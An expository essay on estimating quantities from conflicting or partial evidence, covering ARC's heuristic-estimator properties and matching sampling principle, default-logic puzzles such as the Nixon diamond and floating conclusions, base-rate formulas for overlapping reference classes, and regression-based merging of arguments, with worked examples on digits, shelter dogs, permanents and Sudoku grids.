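Probability theory has an exact version of this for averages. In the earlier example of 100 dogs, 20 were dachshunds with a flea rate of 0.25 and the other 80 had no fleas. Someone who knows only that Flint is a dog can work out in advance what probability they will use, on average, after learning whether Flint is a dachshund. It is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.05, which is the probability they already use. In general, let H′ be some information and let H be that information plus more. The law of iterated expectations states that

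E[E[*Y* | H] | H′] = E[*Y* | H′],

where E[*Y* | H] is the average value of *Y* given H. To get the corresponding property of G, replace the averages with estimates and the information with arguments. If Π′ is part of the larger set Π, then

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′).

Christiano and colleagues call this requirement iterated estimation. A particular estimator G may or may not satisfy it, whereas the law for averages is a theorem.

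For the digits, let Π contain only the proof about √101 and let Π′ be empty. If the proven digit is *d*, the later estimate will be *d* + 85.5. The possible values run from 85.5 to 94.5 and average 90, so G should estimate its later estimate at 90. Once G has the proof about √101 but not the one about √102, the same reasoning gives 90.5.

According to the 2024 paper, when G estimates the expression G(*Y* | Π), it should use only the arguments outside that expression. The expression includes the text of the arguments in Π, but G should not read the proof about √101 there and return 90.5 straight away. Combining arguments can be difficult, and G should not have to predict the result.

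The property requires the inner set to contain the outer one. The equation fails if the inner set is empty and the outer set contains the proof about √101. G can compute that its estimate without arguments is 90, but its estimate of *Y* given the proof is 90.5.

### Error orthogonality

G's errors could average zero and still be predictable from something else. A forecaster whose temperatures are right on average, for example, may be too low every summer and too high every winter. Probability theory also has a law that excludes this:

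E[(*Y* − E[*Y* | H]) × E[*X* | H] | H′] = 0.

The first factor is the error in estimating *Y* from H, and the second is the estimate of another quantity, *X*, also from H. To derive the law, suppose we know H. The estimate of *X* is then a fixed number, and the error averages zero because E[*Y* | H] is the average of *Y* given H. The product therefore averages zero whatever H is, so by the law of iterated expectations it also averages zero given only H′.

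The corresponding property of G is error orthogonality. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then

G((*Y* − G(*Y* | Π)) × G(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

In the digit example, let *X* be the sixth digit of √101. Suppose Π and Π₁ both contain the proof of that digit, and Π₂ is empty. If the digit is *d*, the estimate of *Y* from Π is *d* + 85.5, so the error is the sum of the other nineteen digits minus 85.5. The error averages zero for every value of *d*, so the product does too, as the property requires.

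The result changes if Π is empty, because Π₁ or Π₂ may then contain an argument that Π lacks. There are two such cases:

- The proof is in Π₂ only. G can then work out that *Y* should be 90.5, that the estimate without arguments is 90 and that the estimate of *X* without arguments is 4.5. The product is 0.5 × 4.5, or 2.25.
- The proof is in Π₁ only. The error is now *Y* − 90, which tends to be larger when *d* is larger. The average product is the variance of a random digit, which is 8.25.

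The figure of 8.25 means the digit of √101 could improve the estimate of 90. The best correction is to add *d* − 4.5, which gives *d* + 85.5, the estimate G should return once it has the proof. Error orthogonality therefore requires G to make full use of the arguments it has. Multiaccuracy is a similar requirement for predictions about groups.

Error orthogonality also gives a reason to prefer the larger set of arguments. Let *a* be the estimate of *Y* from Π′ and *b* the estimate from the larger set Π. Then

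(*Y* − *a*)² = (*Y* − *b*)² + 2(*Y* − *b*)(*b* − *a*) + (*b* − *a*)².

If G's estimates are consistent with this algebra, linearity lets us use Π′ to estimate each term separately, and the estimate of the middle term is zero by error orthogonality. The last term is a square, so a G that respects proofs cannot estimate it below zero. G therefore estimates that *b* is at least as accurate as *a*. The accuracy argument for narrower reference classes has the same form. For the digits, the estimated squared error is 165 (20 × 8.25) with no proofs and 156.75 with one.

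That reduction holds only in expectation. In this example the first proof moves the estimate slightly further from 78, and someone who chooses arguments to mislead can move it much further. Proving only the digits of √104, √110, √114 and √116, which are 9, 8, 8 and 9, raises the estimate to 106. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether G should detect this kind of selection or a separate measure should mark such arguments as poor.

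### Special cases and simple inputs

The 2024 paper raises two difficulties with these properties that arise because G has to estimate its own output. One is that a badly designed G might satisfy the properties by treating certain expressions as special cases. Suppose G uses 4.5 for each digit when it has no arguments, but switches to 5 for every remaining digit once it has a proof of one. Its estimate will then rise from 90 to between 95 and 104, whatever the first proof shows. G could still satisfy iterated estimation by recognising any expression of the form G(*Y* | Π), checking that Π contains the arguments it already has, and returning its current estimate. It would return 90 as the forecast of its next estimate, although anyone who knew how it worked could predict the rise.

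This particular G also breaks the rule about irrelevant arguments, because a proof about √101 has no bearing on the other digits. But that rule is informal, so we cannot yet use it to prove that special-casing always fails. It is an open question whether linearity and respect for proofs would prevent special-casing. The paper's goal is for G to satisfy iterated estimation as a result of how it handles expressions in general. The paper compares this to a proof checker, which should check a proof about its own verdicts like any other proof.

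The other difficulty is that the properties do little to constrain G's estimates for simple inputs. They require the estimates to agree with one another, but they don't require G's starting assumptions to be sensible. Even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains G's own code, so neither determines what G should return for the twenty digits. Suppose G treats every unknown digit as certainly 9. With no arguments, it estimates *Y* at 180 and estimates that its later estimate will also be 180, so it satisfies iterated estimation. Yet eighteen of the twenty proofs would lower the estimate, because only √104 and √116 have a 9 in the sixth place.

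Iterated estimation and error orthogonality don't require G to learn from arguments. A G that returned 90 whatever proofs it received would satisfy iterated estimation, although it would not respect proofs. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes the two conditions as mainly "soundness" conditions, which keep estimates consistent, and contrasts them with "completeness" conditions, which require G to take useful information into account. Linearity and respect for proofs do not by themselves ensure that G responds sensibly to arguments. In a 2024 doctoral thesis, Eric Neyman described an algorithm that satisfies both for logical circuits, but its estimates change when it receives arguments that contain no useful information.

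Iterated estimation and error orthogonality are therefore good for testing a proposed G but not for building one. If G already handles simple cases sensibly, checking them can reveal updates it should have made earlier. The 2024 paper also tried replacing the outer G with an average over many similar expressions, but rejected that approach and left open how to formalise the principle of unpredictable errors.

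### From predicting errors to matching sampling

*Competing with sampling* sets out ARC's later approach to the problem, the matching sampling principle, which concerns G's accuracy instead of G's estimates of itself. G receives a network's weights, an explanation not much longer than the weights, and a limit on computing time. It must estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling would in the same time. G must also be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

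This treats tested inputs much like proven digits. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and so has about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average at 1, but G should return 100 divided by the number of inputs, or about 0.0001, because each test changes only one term in the sum of outputs. G should return 1 only if it is given an argument for why the network always outputs 1.

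The estimate of 0.0001 is a poor guide to what to believe about the network, because a hundred random tests with the same result are strong evidence about the untested inputs. Reichenbach would have used that evidence. But ARC wants to know whether an explanation accounts for what a network does, and the gap between 0.0001 and 1 shows that this explanation does not.

The first version of the principle had a loophole much like special-casing, because an explanation could state the network's average output and G could repeat it. The Alignment Research Center closed the loophole by giving the network a second input that selects a question at random, and requiring G to do well on average over all the questions. If that input has 100 bits, there are more than 10³⁰ questions, far too many for an explanation to list the answers.

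"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes many of ARC's methods as building an estimate from terms that, like the twenty digits, are uncorrelated as far as anyone can tell. This is close to the idea behind error orthogonality, since no term then helps predict the error in another. ARC hoped to replace the informal word with a purely numerical test, the total of an estimator's squared errors as its computing time increases. For sampling, the squared error after *n* runs is proportional to 1/*n*, so the total grows without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator with a finite total.

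Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found and the researchers verified with Lean, a proof checker. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator consults its input, and makes it very likely that the version about computing time is also false. Some refined forms of sampling also pass the test without being mechanistic, a weakness of the same kind as special-casing. Hilton and colleagues regard the counterexample as a setback for finding a simple formal substitute for the matching sampling principle, but only a small reason to doubt the principle itself.

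Most of the successes so far show little about how G should use a more detailed explanation. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) gives methods for several problems with random rather than learned parameters, so there is no learned structure for an explanation to describe. For networks with learned structure, the Alignment Research Center admits that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to describe that structure and use it to improve an estimate.

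## What to conclude when neither default is more specific

Each new proof about the twenty digits adds to the estimator's existing proofs, so the larger set of arguments contains the smaller one. Many conflicting arguments do not nest like this. The standard example is the Nixon diamond, named for the shape of its inheritance network. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither class contains the other, so the specificity principle cannot rank the two defaults.

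### Credulous and sceptical reasoning

In Reiter's default logic, the Nixon diamond has two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A credulous reasoner chooses one extension and believes everything in it. A sceptical reasoner believes only what every extension contains, and so forms no opinion about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians usually interpret default logic credulously. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, grants that people often reason this way, adopting one coherent view while knowing there are others. But this policy does not determine what follows from the premises, because two people with the same information can choose different extensions. A reasoner could instead believe whatever appears in at least one extension, but would then believe both that Nixon is a pacifist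 and that he is not.

Scepticism avoids these problems, but a sceptic can discard an argument too early. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, imagines Dixon, a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. By default, people in Chicago own guns, but a stronger default is that pacifists do not. Suppose a sceptic drops the argument that Dixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker as soon as it meets the equally strong argument that he is not because he is a Republican. Nothing then opposes the Chicago default, so the sceptic concludes that Dixon owns a gun, even though he may still be a pacifist. A sceptic who accepts only what holds in every extension avoids this mistake, because in one extension Dixon is a pacifist with no gun.

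Sometimes neither default is more specific but one is stronger, so the two are not really tied. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock points out that if one of two conflicting witnesses is much more reliable, we should believe that one. The Nixon diamond gives no information about the strength of its two defaults.

### Floating conclusions

Suppose Quakers are normally doves, who think military force is never appropriate, and Republicans are normally hawks, who think almost any provocation justifies it. Doves and hawks are both politically extreme. Nixon is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other, so he is extreme in both. Logicians call this a floating conclusion because every extension supports it, but each by a different argument. Matthew Ginsberg, who devised the example, thought a sceptic should accept the conclusion.

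Horty argues against accepting such conclusions with a story about an inheritance. Someone's parents are both about to die, and each has half a million dollars. The person's brother writes that he will get their father's money and the person will get their mother's. Their sister writes that she will get their mother's money and the person will get their father's. Both siblings are extremely reliable, and both letters imply that the person will inherit half a million dollars. Horty thinks the person still should not put down a large deposit on a yacht, which they will lose if the money does not come. At least one letter is wrong, and both may be, because the father may leave everything to the brother and the mother everything to the sister.

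Horty suggests comparing this with a case in which only the brother has written, where it would be reasonable to rely on the money. If the sister's letter should reduce the person's confidence, even though she predicts the same sum, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on a single unopposed argument. Reasoning by cases requires knowing that one of two things is true and that each implies the conclusion. Accepting a floating conclusion resembles this, but the defaults do not guarantee that either extension is correct. Pollock's theory also rejects floating conclusions, because it requires at least one undefeated argument for every conclusion, and here the two arguments defeat each other.

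Prakken defends some floating conclusions with the example of Brigt Rykkje, who was born in the Netherlands but has a Norwegian name. He is probably either Dutch or Norwegian, and people of both nationalities tend to like ice skating, so he probably likes it too. The rules about birthplaces and names are statistical regularities, and a conflict over one man gives no reason to doubt either rule. But when two witnesses contradict each other, that is evidence against both. Prakken would add this as a further default that blocks both testimonies, so no floating conclusion arises.

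*On Floating Conclusions* (Schuster, Broersen and Prakken, 2023) proposes accepting floating conclusions unless there is a reason not to, and gives two such reasons. The conflict may discredit the sources, as it does with the letters, or a compromise may be possible in which the conclusion would be false. The paper illustrates the second reason with two examples that use the rules that people tend to live where they work and where their spouse lives. In Reiter's example, Mary works in Vancouver and her spouse lives in Toronto, so she probably lives in one of those cities. In Horty's variation, Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia, but they may well live between the two, in Washington. Likewise, someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican may have moderate views about military force.

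Schuster and colleagues tested their proposal against intuitions they gathered informally, mostly from academics, so the evidence that people share them is weak. But the proposal has a good rationale apart from these intuitions. Both reasons describe ways the two sides could both be wrong, and a floating conclusion is only as safe as the assumption that at least one side is right.

### Two known rates and an unknown overlap

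Frequencies show how strong each side is, but they still do not settle what happens where two classes overlap. Suppose a shelter has 1,000 dogs, of which 300 have fleas. (All the figures for this shelter are invented.) Of the 350 dogs that scratch a lot, 210 have fleas, which is 60 per cent. Of the 100 dogs with bald patches, 50 have fleas, which is 50 per cent. Milo scratches a lot and has bald patches. The flea rate among dogs with both signs could be almost anything:

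| Dogs with both signs and fleas | Dogs with both signs but no fleas | Flea rate among dogs with both signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 35 | 40 | 47% |
| 35 | 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 0 | 100% |

Every row is consistent with the shelter's figures. Of the 300 dogs with fleas, 210 scratch and 90 don't. Any number of the 50 with bald patches could be among the 210 that scratch, because the other 90 could include the rest. The same is true of the dogs without fleas.

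Reichenbach's advice is to draw no inference until somebody collects statistics for the overlap. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, objects that this ignores useful evidence. If Bernard tests positive on two unrelated tests for a rare disease, he seems more likely to have it than if we knew the result of only one. Another response is to report a range. Kyburg's rules give 0.5 to 0.6, which covers both rates, but every row of the table falls outside it. A range that was certain to include the true rate would run from 0 to 1, which is no more informative than suspending judgement.

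### Thorn's pairs

The remaining response is to estimate a probability for Milo anyway. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn argues that we can usually do this by constructing a narrower class whose frequency we know. For Milo, the construction has three steps:

1. Pair every scratching dog with every bald-patched dog. Both dogs have fleas in 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, of the pairs, and neither has fleas in 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent.
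2. Keep only the pairs in which both dogs have fleas or neither does. Both have fleas in 30/50, or 60 per cent, of these.
3. Pair Milo with himself. This is one of the pairs we kept, because he cannot both have fleas and not have them. His probability of having fleas is therefore 0.6.

For any two rates *r* and *s*, the result is

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)).

This is also Thorn's argument against the received view that no inference is possible. Every pair in the new class contains a scratching dog and a bald-patched dog and meets a further condition, so Thorn counts the class as more specific than either original class. We can calculate the frequency for the new class from rates we already accept. Anyone who prefers the most specific class with a known frequency should therefore use the new class instead of drawing no conclusion. Thorn agrees that statistics for dogs with both signs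 would take priority if we had them, and does not claim that the flea rate among those dogs is 0.6.

A referee pointed out that the construction can continue. With rates of 0.75 and 0.25, the pairs give 0.5, but groups of three that draw twice from the second class give 0.25 and are more specific still. Thorn replies that we can then require the two members from the second class to be the same individual, which restores 0.5. Thorn also limits the size of the groups so that the process ends. Thorn admits that there is no direct argument for such a limit, but without the limit every direct inference would fail. For example, pairing a class that has a rate of 0.6 with itself would change the rate to 9/13, or about 0.69. This reply rescues the method, but it also suggests that specificity means less for constructed classes, because forming pairs tells us nothing new about Milo, whereas learning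 that a dog is a dachshund gives us information about the dog.

More seriously, Thorn's formula ignores the base rate, the frequency in a wider class that contains both of the others. Suppose 80 per cent of Quakers and 20 per cent of Republicans are pacifists. Thorn's formula gives a Quaker Republican a 0.5 probability of being a pacifist, and Thorn regards the answer in such symmetrical cases as almost beyond doubt. But if 20 per cent of people in general are pacifists, being a Republican makes no difference to the probability, so 0.8 is a better estimate.

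### Combining the rates with a base rate

To use the base rate, we can assume that the two memberships are independent given the outcome. For the shelter, this means that among dogs with fleas, those that scratch are as likely as the others to have bald patches, and likewise among dogs without fleas. Of the 300 dogs with fleas, 70 per cent scratch, so we expect 35 of the 50 bald-patched ones to scratch. Of the 700 dogs without fleas, 20 per cent scratch, so we expect 10 of the 50 bald-patched ones to scratch. The estimated flea rate for dogs like Milo is therefore 35/45, or about 0.78.

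The general formula is easiest to derive with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem, a sign multiplies the odds of fleas by its frequency among dogs with fleas divided by its frequency among the others. For scratching, this factor is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. We can also find it from the flea rates, as the odds among scratching dogs (0.6/0.4) divided by the odds among all dogs (0.3/0.7). If the signs are independent given the outcome, we can multiply the original odds by both factors. With a base rate of *a*, this gives

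odds for the overlap = (odds for *r* × odds for *s*) / odds for *a*.

For Milo, the odds are 1.5 × 1 / (3/7), or 3.5, which is a probability of about 0.78. Written with probabilities, the formula is

*rs*(1 − *a*) / (*rs*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)).

The estimate is higher than both 0.6 and 0.5 because both signs are evidence of fleas. Each raises the probability above the base rate of 0.3, so together they raise it further than either does alone. The average of the two rates, 0.55, treats the bald patches as a reason to lower the estimate from 0.6. No average or range that stays between the two rates can reach 0.78. With a different base rate, the same two rates would lead to a different conclusion:

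| Base rate | Effect of scratching | Effect of bald patches | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Raises the probability | Raises it | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | Raises the probability | None | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | Raises the probability | Lowers it | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | Lowers the probability | Lowers it | 0.27 |

Thorn's formula is the special case in which the base rate is 0.5, so it can be badly wrong when the base rate is different. Pollock, in *Joint Probabilities*, considers a disease with a base rate of 0.1 and two tests, each of which raises the probability to 0.4 when positive. Two positive results raise it to 0.8 when the base rate is taken into account. Thorn's formula gives about 0.31, which is lower than the probability after one positive result. Pollock makes this objection to Dempster's rule, another method that uses the same arithmetic.

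The base rate also affects an example in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. Morgan is a Republican banker, and 20 per cent of Republicans and 20 per cent of bankers are pacifists. Kyburg's rule of strength gives a probability of 0.2 that Morgan is a pacifist. The method proposed in the paper gives less than 0.2 because it treats the two facts as separate evidence against pacifism. That is reasonable if more than 20 per cent of all people are pacifists. But if only five per cent are, both facts are evidence that Morgan is a pacifist, and the formula gives about 0.54.

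Pollock derives the same formula by considering every possible choice of three sets that have the given rates within a very large population. In almost all of these choices, the rate in the overlap is close to the formula's result, which Pollock calls the rate's expectable value. He also tested the formula with 13 people, who had five seconds to look for the words "box" and "cat" in each of 100 paragraphs. He used the formula to predict how often a word would be absent when two people both did not see it. On average, the measured frequency was 0.995 times the predicted one. This supports the formula for tasks in which people's mistakes have little in common.

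Thorn objects that Pollock's argument makes us almost certain of a rate in the overlap that nobody has observed. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Thorn's own method of counting possible groups of soldiers, since most real classes are not random selections. It is safer to treat 0.78 as an estimate for Milo than as a finding about dogs with both signs. Thorn also objects that Pollock takes the base rate from the class of all objects, in which almost any property is extremely rare. Using a more relevant population, such as the dogs in the shelter, avoids this, but somebody has to choose that population, so part of the reference class problem remains.

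### When the two signs interact

The estimate fails when something other than fleas connects the two signs. Suppose some dogs in the shelter have an allergy that causes both scratching and bald patches. Among dogs without fleas, 40 now have both signs, instead of the 10 we would expect if the signs were independent. The flea rate among dogs with both signs is then 35/75, or about 0.47. This is lower than the rate for either sign alone, but the formula still gives 0.78 because the base rate and the two separate rates have not changed. In a dog that scratches, bald patches suggest the allergy and so make fleas less likely.

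Pollock gives an exact correction, which multiplies the estimated odds by α/β. The term α is the frequency of bald patches among dogs that have fleas and scratch, divided by the frequency among all dogs with fleas. The term β is the same ratio for dogs without fleas. Here α is 1 and β is 4, so the odds fall from 3.5 to 0.875, a probability of 0.47. The correction explains the error, but calculating α and β requires the missing statistics about dogs that both scratch and have bald patches.

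Pollock expects the assumption of independence to work better for signs of a condition than for its causes. For example, if we know that a dead person was shot, the shooting explains the death, so poisoning is less likely than it would be for other deaths. This makes α less than 1, and the formula then overestimates the probability of death for someone who was both poisoned and shot. If severe infestations tend to cause both scratching and bald patches, α is greater than 1 and the formula gives too low a figure. Pollock's remedy is to divide the cases, for example into severe and mild infestations, and apply the formula to each group.

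People can also choose their classes in ways that create an interaction. Quakers who join the Republican Party may be the ones who were already least committed to pacifism. The formula would then overestimate the probability that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist, even if all three rates were exact. In the earlier hospital example, the formula underestimates the probability that older diabetics return, giving 0.51 when the true value is 0.6. Repeated group corrections give 0.47, which is less accurate.

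### Evidence that would decide between the responses

The best evidence is a sample of dogs with both signs. If the sample is small, shrinkage can combine it with the formula's estimate. Suppose the vet examines 10 such dogs and finds fleas on four of them. If the vet gives the formula's 0.78 the same weight as 10 observations, the result is about 0.59. Unless there is reason to expect an interaction, shrinking towards 0.78 makes more sense than shrinking towards 0.6 or 0.5, because 0.78 is based on both signs.

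The vet can also check for an interaction by counting the dogs with both signs, without testing any more dogs for fleas. If the signs are independent given the outcome, 45 dogs should have both. With the allergy, 75 dogs have both. A count far from 45 shows that the assumption of independence is wrong, but a count close to 45 does not prove it right, because two errors may cancel. If 25 dogs with fleas and 20 without have both signs, the total is still 45, but the flea rate among them is 0.56.

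Without data on the overlap, the vet needs a base rate and some knowledge of what causes the two signs. Even a rough base rate is useful, because if it is clearly below both rates, both signs count in favour of fleas. The vet can then reasonably estimate the overlap, as long as the signs seem to have no other common cause. If they have one and nobody knows how common it is, a wide range is better than a single number. If even the base rate is unknown, 0.6 and 0.5 do not show whether the two signs together make fleas more or less likely, so Reichenbach's advice to suspend judgement is sound.

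## Combining heuristic arguments that do not contain one another

The vet could only guess at Milo's chance of having fleas because nobody had examined the dogs with both signs. A heuristic estimator G can face a similar tie when one argument explains part of a calculation, another explains a different part, and neither contains the other. As with the Nixon diamond, specificity cannot rank them. But the expression and the two arguments already determine everything G's estimate depends on, so no survey is needed.

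Some arguments that do not contain one another are easy to combine. In the sum of twenty digits, for example, G uses both the proofs about √101 and √102. Combining arguments is harder when they partly overlap, because adding their results counts the shared part twice.

### Accuracy over many similar expressions

Error orthogonality is hard to test because it concerns G's estimates of its own errors. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues also try a more objective requirement, which concerns G's average error over many similar expressions. Let *D* be a distribution of expressions, *Y* the value of an expression drawn from it, and *f* an estimate of *Y*. Let *X* be a predictor, meaning some other quantity that we can compute quickly from the expression. The estimate is accurate with respect to *X* if

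E[(*Y* − *f*)*X*] = 0,

where E is the average over *D*. It is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if this holds for each of them, a term borrowed from the work on predictions for overlapping groups.

For example, let *Y* = 2*c* + 3*d*, where *c* and *d* are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate *f* = 3*d* has an error of 2*c*. This error averages 0, but the estimate is not accurate with respect to *c*, because the error times *c* averages 2 rather than 0.

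Accuracy with respect to *X* means that adding a multiple of *X* cannot improve the estimate. If we add *tX* to *f*, the average squared error becomes

E[(*Y* − *f*)²] − 2*t*E[(*Y* − *f*)*X*] + *t*²E[*X*²].

This is smallest when *t* = E[(*Y* − *f*)*X*] / E[*X*²], which is zero exactly when *f* is accurate with respect to *X*. In the example, the best *t* for the predictor *c* is 2, and adding 2*c* makes the estimate exact.

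This suggests a way to merge arguments. Suppose one argument gives the estimate *A* and another gives *B*. We can use *uA* + *vB*, with the weights *u* and *v* that minimise the average squared error over *D*. Statisticians call this linear regression. If adding a multiple of *A* or *B* could improve the result, the weights would not have been the best ones, so the merged estimate is accurate with respect to both. It is also self-accurate, which means that its error is uncorrelated with the estimate itself and that rescaling it would not help. The best weights satisfy

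*u*E[*A*²] + *v*E[*AB*] = E[*AY*]

*u*E[*AB*] + *v*E[*B*²] = E[*BY*].

To solve these equations we need E[*AB*], which depends on how far the two arguments overlap.

### Adding up pairings

Christiano and colleagues first test this on the average product of several jointly normal variables (variables for which every weighted sum follows a bell curve), each with average 0. By a 1918 theorem of Isserlis, we can find this average by dividing the variables into pairs, multiplying the covariances of the pairs, and adding up the results for every possible pairing. Four variables have three pairings. If *C*₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on, then

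E[*Z*₁*Z*₂*Z*₃*Z*₄] = *C*₁₂*C*₃₄ + *C*₁₃*C*₂₄ + *C*₁₄*C*₂₃.

For instance, if every covariance is 0.5, the average product is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. Eight variables have 105 pairings and twenty have more than 650 million, so the full sum soon becomes too long to compute. An argument in this setting gives the total for some of the pairings.

For the distribution *D*, the paper draws each covariance independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The products for different pairings are then uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. This simplifies the regression equations, because E[*AB*] is the number of pairings that *A* and *B* share, and E[*A*²] and E[*AY*] both equal the number of pairings in *A*.

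Suppose *A* is the sum of the first two products above and *B* is the sum of the last two. They share *C*₁₃*C*₂₄. The equations become 2*u* + *v* = 2 and *u* + 2*v* = 2, so both weights are 2/3.

| Estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero | 3 |
| *A* alone, or *B* alone | 1 |
| *A* + *B* | 1 |
| Average of *A* and *B* | 0.5 |
| ⅔*A* + ⅔*B* | 0.33 |

More generally, if each argument covers *s* pairings and the two share *k* of them, each gets a weight of *s*/(*s* + *k*). If they share nothing, both weights are 1 and we should add the estimates. If they are identical, both weights are ½ and we should average them. If *A* contains everything in *B* and more, *A* gets a weight of 1 and *B* gets 0. Regression therefore uses only the more detailed argument when one contains the other, as the specificity principle would, and it also gives a definite answer when neither contains the other.

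With four variables, we can add the three products directly, so there is no need to merge arguments. But an argument can cover too many pairings to list. For example, we can split 100 variables into 25 groups of four and consider only pairings within the groups. Each group contributes a sum of three products, and multiplying the 25 sums gives the total for 3²⁵ pairings, or about 850 billion. If another argument groups the variables differently, G has to compute how many pairings the two arguments share.

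### Why the overlap is hard to count

Christiano and colleagues prove that computing this overlap is #P-hard. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems where the task is to count solutions and any proposed solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give one for every problem in #P.

The proof shows that counting shared pairings can answer a standard counting problem: how many settings of some on/off switches satisfy a list of conditions, each of which involves three switches? Take three switches and two conditions. The first condition is that at least one switch is on. The second is that switch 1 is off, switch 2 is on or switch 3 is off. The proof constructs two arguments:

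- *A* has a pairing for each of the eight settings of the switches, whether or not they satisfy the conditions.
- *B* has a pairing for each way to satisfy the two conditions separately. Each condition allows seven settings, so there are 49 pairings, most of which set the same switch differently in the two conditions.

The pairings in both *A* and *B* correspond to the six settings that satisfy both conditions. With hundreds of switches, both arguments are still short enough to write down, but counting the shared pairings is as hard as the original problem. Even deciding whether any setting works seems very hard. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) gives the claim that no fast method for this exists as an example of something mathematicians strongly believe without a proof.

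Finding the regression weights another way would not help. If *A* covers *s* pairings, the first equation gives *k* = *s*(1 − *u*)/*v*, so anyone who knew the exact weights could compute the overlap.

The theorem does not rule out a more complicated formula that is accurate and quick to compute but does not simply weight the two estimates. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no such formula exists, and that no fast heuristic estimator can be both self-accurate and multiaccurate for all arguments of this kind. An argument could include advice about how to merge it with others, but G would probably need advice about every pair of arguments.

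### Estimating the overlap instead

An approximate merge may be good enough. Christiano and colleagues call an estimate approximately accurate with respect to *X* if the best correction by a multiple of *X* would be small compared with the estimate. Their algorithm estimates the overlap between *A* and *B* by drawing random pairings from *B* and checking how many are also in *A*. If *B* covers a billion pairings and 30 of 100 random ones are in *A*, the estimated overlap is 300 million. The algorithm then uses this number in the regression.

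Drawing random pairings works much better than drawing random expressions from *D* and averaging *AB*. Suppose *A* and *B* are the same product of 20 covariances. Then *AB* has an average of 1, but its variance is 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion, so an ordinary sample would give almost no information about the average.

The algorithm is provably efficient only if the arguments are not too close to redundant. The proof measures redundancy by the smallest singular value, σ, of the matrix of correlations between the estimates. For two arguments that each cover *s* pairings and share *k* of them, σ is 1 − *k*/*s*, so it is 0.5 if they share half their pairings and 0.1 if they share nine-tenths. The proven upper bound on the number of samples is proportional to 1/σ⁴, so it is 625 times higher in the second case. If two very large arguments differ by a single pairing, the bound is too high to be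 useful. Nobody knows σ in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate it as it runs.

Ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, would probably remove the dependence on σ, but Christiano and colleagues expect that the result would not always be even approximately self-accurate. They want to keep that requirement because approximate accuracy allows larger errors for larger estimates, so without self-accuracy, an estimate of pure random noise could count as approximately accurate if the noise were very large. They leave open whether some other method can merge any set of these arguments quickly and meet all the requirements.

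### Three estimates of a permanent

The second case study has easy regression weights but runs into a different problem. To find the permanent of a square matrix, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. This is #P-hard even if every entry is 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues consider three quick estimates for a matrix with *n* rows:

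- The row estimate ignores the rule about columns. It is the product of the row sums, multiplied by *n*!/*n*ⁿ.
- The column estimate ignores the rule about rows. It is the product of the column sums, multiplied by *n*!/*n*ⁿ.
- The matrix estimate ignores both rules. It is the *n*th power of the sum of all the entries, multiplied by *n*!/*n*²ⁿ.

The row and column estimates each use information that the other does not. If the entries of a 3 × 3 matrix are drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, regression gives these two estimates weights of about 0.87 each and the matrix estimate a weight of about −0.30. The table shows the results of applying these weights to two matrices. The "staircase" matrix has rows 1 1 1, 1 1 0 and 1 0 0, and the "corner" matrix has 10 in one corner and 0.1 everywhere else.

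| | Staircase | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| True permanent | 1 | 0.204 |
| Row estimate | 1.33 | 0.204 |
| Column estimate | 1.33 | 0.204 |
| Matrix estimate | 1.78 | 10.37 |
| Regression | 1.80 | −2.73 |
| Row × column ÷ matrix | 1.00 | 0.004 |

Every entry of the corner matrix is positive, so its permanent cannot be negative. Yet regression combines the row and column estimates, which are exactly right, with the matrix estimate and gives −2.73. A G that respects proofs should never return a negative estimate once someone points out that the entries are positive. G could return a fixed positive number for all such matrices, but Christiano and colleagues reject this because it would ignore all three estimates.

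They find the formula in the last row of the table more natural. It multiplies the matrix estimate by row/matrix to account for the rule about rows, and by column/matrix to account for the rule about columns. It has the same form as the calculation for Milo, which multiplied the odds for two signs and divided by the base odds.

This formula can be very accurate. Gabriel Wu discusses how to estimate the number of valid Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once. Treating all 27 constraints as independent gives an estimate below one, while the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. About 1.09 × 10⁵⁰ grids have correct boxes. About 8.52 × 10³⁵ of these also have correct rows and, by symmetry, the same number have correct columns. Multiplying the row and column figures and dividing by the box figure gives about 6.7 × 10²¹.

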